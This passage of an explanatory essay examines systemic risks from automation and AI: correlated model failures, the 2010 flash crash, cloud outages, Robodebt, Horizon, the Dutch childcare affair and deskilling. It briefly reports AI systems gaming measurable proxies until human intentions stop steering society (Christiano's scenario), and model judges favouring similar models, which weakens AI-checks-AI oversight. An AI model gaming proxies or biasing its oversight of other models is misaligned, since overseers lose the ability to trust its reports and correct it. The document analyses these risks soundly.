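3. Some other nodes in B lose their connection to the main body, so they fail too.
4. Their partners in A fail, and the process repeats until it stops or nothing is left.

For two random networks with k links per node on average, let p be the fraction of A that survives the first accident and P the fraction of all nodes in each network that still works at the end. Then

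P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

If k is 4, a single network keeps a connected main body until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes at random, whereas the two interdependent networks collapse after one of them loses about 39 per cent. The collapse is also abrupt. For an initial loss of 38 per cent, the equation gives a final P of about 37 per cent, but for 39 per cent its only solution is zero. An engineer who watched the system through losses of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would have little warning.

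These results depend heavily on the assumption that each node has exactly one partner and fails at once without it. A hospital with a generator and three days of diesel can keep running when the grid fails. Later work by the same group found that if enough nodes can function without a partner, the abrupt collapse becomes a gradual decline. Neither model includes people who make repairs, and nobody has measured thresholds or dependencies for a whole economy. Still, the models give a reason not to treat a long record of small, contained failures as proof that a system is safe.

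### Ten firms and one model

In a shared-model failure, firms that rely on the same AI model fail at the same time without one failure causing another. This can happen even to firms that have no dealings with one another.

Suppose ten firms each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail in the same year is 0.01 to the power of ten, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten firms use the same model, the chance that it fails for all of them in the same year is 1 per cent.

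The average number of firms that fail is 0.1 a year whether they share a model or use independent ones, so an auditor who examined each firm separately would find no difference. The chance that at least one firm fails in a year is lower with a shared model, at 1 per cent compared with 9.6 per cent for independent models. Which arrangement is better depends on what people need. If ten banks handle payments and customers of a failed bank can use another, it is far better for one bank to fail about every ten years than for all ten to fail once a century.

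Firms lose most of the protection of being independent even if they share only part of their risk. If a tenth of each firm's risk comes from something all ten have in common, such as the same training data, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that they all fail together, which is far higher than if their risks were independent.

According to Reason, the housing website Zillow wrote off $304 million and shut its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing algorithm misjudged the market. If most mortgage lenders had valued houses with the same algorithm, the same errors would have affected their loans as well as Zillow's purchases.

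Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it never breaks down. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank them with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

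If both firms use the same algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use human evaluators, the second firm usually gets its own evaluator's first choice, so the two hires draw on separate judgements. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it. The result requires the algorithm's advantage in accuracy to be small enough. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it is better for everyone in this model.

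Using several suppliers would solve the problem if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

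Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves, which is a problem for using one AI to check another.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Agreement on exam questions may also overstate agreement at work, where firms give models different instructions and different data. And better models make fewer errors, so they could fail together less often even as they share a larger proportion of their remaining errors. The studies do show that firms can't assume their models will fail independently just because they come from different suppliers.

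### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of automated systems amplifying one another's behaviour. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in a joint report that September.

Prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 p.m., a large fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The fund used a program that aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size, for which the same fund had mixed manual and automated trading, had taken more than five hours.

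High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they wanted to reduce their holdings and began selling, largely to one another. This raised the volume, which the fund's program treated as a sign that the market could absorb more, so it sold faster. But much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

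One second later, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover when trading resumed, even though the fund's program was still selling. The pause worked because it broke the loop in which selling raised trading volume and higher volume triggered more selling, and because people with money to spend, some of them trading through programs, still thought the contracts were worth buying.

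The pause didn't protect individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too sharply, and their staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. So few buyers were left that some shares sold for a cent each. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the securities' earlier values. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, and regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares as well.

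According to the official account, the fund's program played a central part in the crash, though others have disputed how much it mattered. In 2016, the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, which American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. The programs only had to react to the same signals faster than people could step in, and did not need to be intelligent or share any code.

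### What financial authorities expect from AI

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also thought that AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on which suppliers firms depended on. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities it oversees for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests designed around AI.

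These are warnings about what could happen, and some evidence goes against them. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic herding experiment on language models. Each trader receives some private information and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their private information than human subjects had, and so followed the crowd less, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. This is encouraging about one source of crashes, but programs that never copy one another will still sell together if they interpret the same news in the same way.

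### Shared suppliers

Firms that use different AI models may still run them in the same data centres. Just before 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service in northern Virginia failed. Amazon traced the failure to two copies of a program that kept network addresses up to date for a database service. One copy was running late and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left the database with no address. The program could not repair the error, so engineers fixed it by hand.

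Amazon restored the database in under three hours. But the system that manages its virtual servers relied on the database, and by then it had built up more work than it could clear. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering that system, and full recovery took until the afternoon. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and many other services. Woods describes it as a single breakdown in one layer that took critical services away from many "unrelated" organisations, and notes that outages at Microsoft's cloud and the internet company Cloudflare followed within about a month.

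Conventional automation, not AI, caused this failure. It matters for AI because a bank that buys models from two vendors, so that one can back up the other, may still depend on Amazon's servers for both. The aviation study that Woods summarises found the same problem on aircraft, where complicated automation could hide connections that turned a backup into a single point of failure.

Kitson (2026) points out in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* that only a few companies can supply computing on this scale. Leaving them would not necessarily make a firm safer, since a small company's own server room may well fail more often than Amazon does. But if firms ran their own servers, their failures would happen on different days.

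### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

The air traffic and Microsoft failures came within a week of trouble at several banks, Apple, the payroll software company Workday and the National Security Agency. Many people suspected a common cause. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a malicious actor.

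A more plausible theory is that botched repairs of AI-found flaws were to blame, which is the explanation Senator Warner's spokesperson gave for the banks and the NSA. The number of repairs had grown. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. But the Washington Sun's report that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress this explanation relied on three unnamed people, and the spokesperson's statement included no technical evidence.

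Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) concluded that official explanations contradicted the theory that AI patches were responsible. This is true for air traffic control, where the competing accounts all concern network equipment and none mentions AI. Microsoft has also denied that AI agents played any part in its outage. The other cases are less clear. EconoTimes reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in on-premises hardware and the NSA blamed planned maintenance. Either explanation could describe a failed security repair or something unrelated.

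So no evidence supports the AI explanation for the two largest failures, and the cause remains unknown for the banks and the NSA. To find out, investigators would need the organisations' change records, which would show what engineers had installed before each failure and whether an AI had found the flaw they were trying to fix.

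## Why damage can build up for years unnoticed

People notice within minutes when a country's flights stop, but wrongly refused benefit claims can pile up for years while the benefits office's figures improve. One reason is that managers watch a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as the number of cases closed instead of the number decided justly.

### Getting what people can measure

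The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known account of how proxies could go wrong across a whole society in the first part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). The second part is about AI systems that seek influence, but the first part doesn't depend on such systems. His account is roughly as follows.

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows success.
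2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.
3. People therefore give AI systems proxies to pursue, and at first this works.
4. As the systems improve, they raise the proxies in ways that no longer serve the original purpose.
5. People correct the proxies for a while. Eventually the job becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so they hand that to AI systems too, which again pursue something easy to measure.
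6. Human intentions gradually stop determining where society goes.

In Christiano's scenario, a police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer ends up hiding its failures and coercing people who might complain. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. He expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

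Christiano attributes this to a failure to solve "intent alignment", getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, worries that it could happen even if developers solved that problem. For example, if a police chief asks for fewer complaints, an obedient system may reduce complaints without fixing the problems behind them.

An obvious objection is that people notice bad measures and correct them. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a standard method for solving optimisation problems, once used a computer to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up on the computer's plans and ate sensibly. Most published cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective are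 also benign, and designers can typically fix the objective, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026).

But Dantzig could see that his diet plans were absurd before he followed them. Clarke's example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, is less reassuring, because the police were under-reporting crime and outsiders took some time to find out. Officers' pay and promotion had come to depend on CompStat's figures. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough, and even the lower one is a large improvement.

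Clarke also explains why people may keep a measure they know is bad. The first police chief to abandon it will look worse than colleagues who keep it, and companies that profit from a measure can lobby against changing it. People can also argue more easily from a rising graph that all is well than from a vague sense that something is wrong.

None of this requires AI, and steps 1 to 4 already happen in police forces and universities. Christiano's answer to the objection depends on step 5, which is a forecast. People might instead use AI to check proxies against what they are meant to measure, for instance by interviewing thousands of crime victims a week. Whether that works depends on who commissions the interviews and how they judge the results.

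### When maximising a proxy does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of proxies that leave something out. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) illustrates the model with a small example that also fits a benefits office.

Let x be how fast the office decides claims and y how carefully it decides them. Neither can fall below zero, and the total value of the work is x + y. The office has limited staff, so

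2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best it can do is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose it starts at x = 3 and y = 3, for a total of 6, and its managers measure only speed. At first they can use spare capacity to raise x to about 3.58 without reducing care, and the total rises to 6.58. After that, more speed means less care. If they keep increasing speed, x reaches about 4.25, y falls to 0, and the total falls to 4.25.

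Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. If resources are limited and every feature of the work uses some of them, maximising the proxy drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. This happens because the office can keep gaining a little more speed by giving up whatever care remains.

That isn't always harmful. An office that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a total of 4, so finishing at 4.25 is a slight gain. Neth therefore proposes a further condition. Maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

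The example also shows the value of a floor. If the law requires y to be at least 2, the managers finish at x = 4 and y = 2. The total is then 6, which is no worse than where they began. In a real office, the floor might be a right to a hearing before the state reclaims any money.

These results describe where the process ends, but not how quickly it gets there. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop when things start getting worse, but the decline is hard to notice when people measure only the proxy and the effects arrive late.

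*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a different model, in which a score is the true value plus an error. If both parts follow independent bell curves and true value has twice the variance of the error, about two-thirds of each extra point in a very high score reflects true value, so picking only the highest scores still helps. But if enormous errors are much more common than enormous true values, the top scores mostly reflect errors.

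*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the largest errors also tend to occur where true value is low. In this example, true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. A debt-recovery team that pursues the largest debts first would have this problem if the largest debts were mostly mistakes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of which kind of error most real proxies have.

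More capable AI can make a flawed proxy more dangerous because it optimizes the proxy harder. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes will cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability to the right level produces valuable results. In the benefits office, the managers should have stopped at 3.58.

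### Drift towards the edge of safety

An organisation can also become more dangerous without anyone changing its targets. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial accidents to explain how this happens. Workers always have some freedom in how they do a job, and they try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers press workers to cut costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. These two pressures push the variations towards the limit of safe performance.

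Backup protections make this hard to see because, as Cook also argued, one lapse does no harm while the other defences hold. How close one worker is to the limit also depends on what people in other departments have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open, but people in separate departments had already reduced its margin of safety through decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. He thought preventing the final mistake in such a case would probably only have delayed the accident until another mistake set it off.

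The same thing could happen in the claims office whose AI model makes 10,000 errors a year. Staff reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, and the appeals team catches 90 per cent of the rest, so 100 go uncaught. Over time, the reviewers may start to hurry because the AI is nearly always right and the appeals team is there to catch mistakes. The appeals team may hurry too, because reviewers have already seen every case. If each group then catches only half of the errors that reach it, 2,500 go uncaught instead of 100. But the number of errors the office finds also falls, from 9,900 to 7,500, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement.

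Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to show workers where the limit is and let them practise near it. The office could do this by planting decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch.

His evidence comes mostly from organisations that had accidents, so it cannot show how many others faced the same pressures and stayed safe. The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied stayed safe under those pressures for years, but they relied on a lot of training, which an office that buys AI to save money may not want to pay for.

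### Scattered victims

Many people may know that something has gone wrong in their own case without knowing about one another. Suppose an AI model wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year and one in twenty complains. If the 500 complaints are spread evenly across 100 local offices, each office receives five, among hundreds from people the model was right to refuse. Someone who read all 500 together might see that they came from seasonal workers. If each office answers complaints by running the same model again, it will reject all five.

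Delay makes the cause of harm harder to trace, as it did with leaded petrol. It also weakens the victims' evidence, because people throw away payslips and forget dates. The best-documented cases come from public inquiries, which examine only harm that somebody eventually exposed, so they can show how long harm took to come to light but not how often it is never discovered.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its central calculation was simple arithmetic, and it used no AI.

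Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less. The welfare agency, Centrelink, had long used computers to compare the income people reported with their tax records. When the two didn't match, Centrelink staff would normally investigate, and might get payslips from the person's employer. The Robodebt program largely removed that step. Unless the person supplied better evidence, it spread their income evenly over the period in the tax records, often a full year, and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight. Some people had to account for earnings as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, the starting date given in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

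Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady, but it can produce a false debt when they vary. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefit for six months while earning nothing. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing. An expert witness to the royal commission pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

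The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a parliamentary committee's report. The amount of money recovered was a poor measure of how many overpayments had been corrected, because the scheme looked more successful whenever someone paid a debt they did not owe.

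Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recorded. Oversight bodies held several inquiries, and tribunal members rejected the use of averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish those first-instance rulings, so the government could lose a case and go on applying the rule to everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the practice was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft.

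To address each of these failures, the Royal Commission called for the tribunal to publish important first-instance decisions, for officials to stop leaving legal advice in draft, for a stronger Ombudsman, and for better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

Legal action ended the scheme. In November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, and the court declared the debt in that case unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reported that in 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims.

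Since the program worked as specified, most of the blame lies with people. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, condemned "dishonesty and collusion" and recommended referring individuals for civil action or criminal prosecution, according to AAP's *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'*. The public knew about the harm within 18 months, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that officials can keep a harmful system going than that the harm can go unnoticed.

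### Horizon

The harm done by the British Post Office's Horizon system stayed hidden for much longer. Horizon was conventional accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters owned many of those branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Errors in the software could make money appear to be missing when it was not.

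British courts convicted about 1,000 people during the years examined by the public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal, The Independent reported. More than 10,000 people were seeking redress by July 2025, and the inquiry found that the scandal may have led to at least 13 suicides, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

Each sub-postmaster could see the accounts of only one branch, and many later said that Post Office staff had told them nobody else had this problem. The accounts would have looked much the same whether a sub-postmaster had stolen money or the software had made an error. The Post Office ran the system, investigated the shortfalls, demanded the money and, in England and Wales, brought most of the prosecutions. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to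 the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters whose branch accounts had shown shortfalls. Ten more years passed before the High Court ruled, in a lawsuit brought by 555 sub-postmasters, that errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could have caused such shortfalls.

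Here the software was faulty, but that does not explain why it took twenty years to establish this. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior people at the Post Office knew of errors in the original system and "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). An AI model that explained its figures might have helped the sub-postmasters, provided that they could question it and the Post Office could not choose which answers to disclose.

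### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch case is the only one of the three in which officials used a program that learned from data. From 2012, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in childcare benefit forms incorrectly. It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded back earlier payments, NL Times (2020) reported. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

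The tax authority used a *risk classification model*, an algorithmic system that scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy (Amnesty International, 2021). The scores helped determine which parents a civil servant would check. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as others to face supervisory action (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

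A score learned from past checks can make its own bias look like a real difference between groups. Imagine two groups of 1,000 families, with 100 mistaken applications in each. If officials check 200 families at random from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A program that learns from the list of discovered mistakes, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate the first group as twice as risky. Officials will then check that group even more. Such scores carry this risk in general, but it may not explain the whole Dutch disparity. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax authority also admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals.

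Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually made the affair public, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded in 2024 that the cabinet and parliament had failed people, that the tax authority and other agencies had acted unlawfully, and that the courts had offered no protection. The harsh political climate had allowed the hunt for fraud to continue for years largely unnoticed, according to NL Times (2024).

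The model influenced whom officials checked, but it did not set the penalty. Until 2019, officials and the highest administrative court read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a small mistake. If the tax authority had chosen families by lottery instead, the selection would have been fairer, but a parent who was picked and had made a mistake on a form would still have been told to repay the whole year's benefit.

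## Why a replaced part is hard to put back

Australia ended Robodebt's income averaging by telling officials to stop using it. An order like that works only if the organisation can still do the job some other way. Stanford University's outpatient endoscopy unit could still do colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) without AI after a three-month trial of a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors found precancerous growths in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the tool and 41.8 per cent without it, and the unit did not keep it (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025).

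Little else in a hospital changes in the first three months after it adopts an AI tool. After ten years, the doctors might have lost the skill that the tool replaced, and the hospital might have trained nobody new. Other departments might have reorganised their work around the tool, and a hospital that gave it up alone might lose patients to its competitors. People also learn more about a tool's effects the longer they use it, so they may not know enough to want it gone until removing it has become expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980.

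### What happened to doctors' detection rates

Colonoscopy is useful for studying skill loss because clinics routinely measure doctors' performance. They usually use the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

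This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou thinks the time doctors spent looking could have affected the result significantly, but nobody had data on it.

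Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also point out that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the doctors found only about 90 of these across both periods, so the study could have missed a sizeable change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then to 36.3 per cent without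 it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the 36.3 per cent was not significantly different from the original 31.9 per cent.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23 per cent is within the margin of error, and three of the other doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

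If the effect does fade, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive without losing much skill, and a hospital could reverse that fairly easily. But all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout. A supermarket buyer whose job disappeared ten years ago has had no practice since, and we can't tell from either study how much of the work he would remember.

Randomised experiments are better at isolating the effect of AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran a 15-minute experiment, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, in which people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant and then did three more without it. Those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three, and the others solved 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent, compared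 with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints, though people chose how to use it. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so the gap probably reflects less practice or less effort.

### Fewer trainees

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its employees do, because experienced people retire. The office that decides a million claims a year needs about 230 caseworkers if each decides 20 claims a day on 220 days a year. Suppose it has handed the work to AI and now wants the caseworkers back. Training takes three years, and each experienced caseworker can train two newcomers at a time.

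If an office can triple its number of experienced caseworkers every three years by training new ones, 80 caseworkers become 240 after three years. If only 10 remain, the office has 30 after three years, 90 after six and 270 after nine. These figures are invented, and growth would be slower if caseworkers resigned or if young people were unwilling to spend three years learning a job that the office had already abolished once.

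The best data on whether employers are hiring fewer beginners come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The study ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The first version of the study, published that August, reported 13 per cent using a different method.

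Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Employers were hiring fewer young people into the exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them.

Economists disagree about the cause. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the pandemic. Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management sees a general "low-hire, low-fire" job market, which would hurt anyone looking for a first job.

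Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed this gap, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at the kind of work they do. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT was released. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

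An organisation that wants people to do the work again will need experienced staff. If it hires few beginners now, it will have few experienced staff in ten years, whether AI or interest rates caused the drop in hiring. An 11 per cent fall still leaves most training in place, though, and hiring could recover.

Beginners who do get hired may learn less if AI does the exercises. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered exam results by 17 per cent once the tutor was removed. In another trial, 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help later scored about 50 per cent on a quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Both trials measured short-term learning and did not follow people into a career.

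Training can also collapse because of a forecast. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later, that advice looks premature. If hospitals had followed it, they would now be short of radiologists even though AI has not taken over their work.

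Price's main example is COBOL, a programming language that many American government systems still use but few beginners learn. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states called COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. This worked because the retired programmers were still alive and willing to help. Price thinks governments should keep a reserve of workers in essential occupations.

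### When the rest of the system has moved on

Even if all 230 caseworkers came back with their skills intact, they might not be able to do the job, because of changes that made sense while the AI was working. Suppose that AI decides claims so cheaply that the government starts reassessing everyone three times a year, and makes the form twice as long because no person has to read it. There are now three million decisions a year, and a caseworker can make only 10 a day, so the office needs about 1,360 caseworkers, six times as many as before. It has also sold the caseworkers' old building, and landlords now expect an answer the same day.

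*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how AI is becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications networks while itself depending on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator needs AI to restore power after a blackout, and the data centre needs that power to run the AI, neither can restart without the other. Backup generators can power the data centre until their fuel runs out. Engineers can also design a grid to split into sections that meet their own demand, which is called "islanding" (The Conversation).

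Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would increase dependence on it and leave fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

They propose applying established practices for introducing new technology safely now, before changes to AI models and their role in infrastructure make problems too costly to fix. They address federal and state governments as well as companies, and argue that the AI industry has enough momentum to bear the cost of resilience measures. The advice on timing is sound if dependence grows as they expect, but it is harder to follow where nobody yet knows which uses of AI will become essential, because a company can't afford to prepare for the loss of every tool it tries.

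ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, assesses the infrastructure that AI runs on against the US cybersecurity agency's criteria for critical infrastructure. One criterion is whether disruption would do debilitating harm to security, the economy or public health. AI infrastructure is increasingly likely to meet this criterion as more essential services come to rely on AI.

### Reverting alone

A supermarket chain that wants its buyers back also has to consider its rivals. Suppose it makes a profit of £20 million on sales of £1 billion a year. Keeping enough buyers and spare stock to manage without AI would cost £10 million a year, half its profit. Its purchasing tool has a 2 per cent chance of failing badly each year. Without a fallback, such a failure would cost the chain £200 million, and its customers and suppliers another £600 million.

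The fallback therefore saves the chain an average of £4 million a year (0.02 × £200 million) but saves everyone together £16 million. It is worth having overall, but the chain loses money by paying for it. There is also an 82 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a failure (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). By then the chain would have spent £100 million on the fallback while its rivals used the same amount to cut prices, and its shareholders might well have replaced the managers who insisted on the spending.

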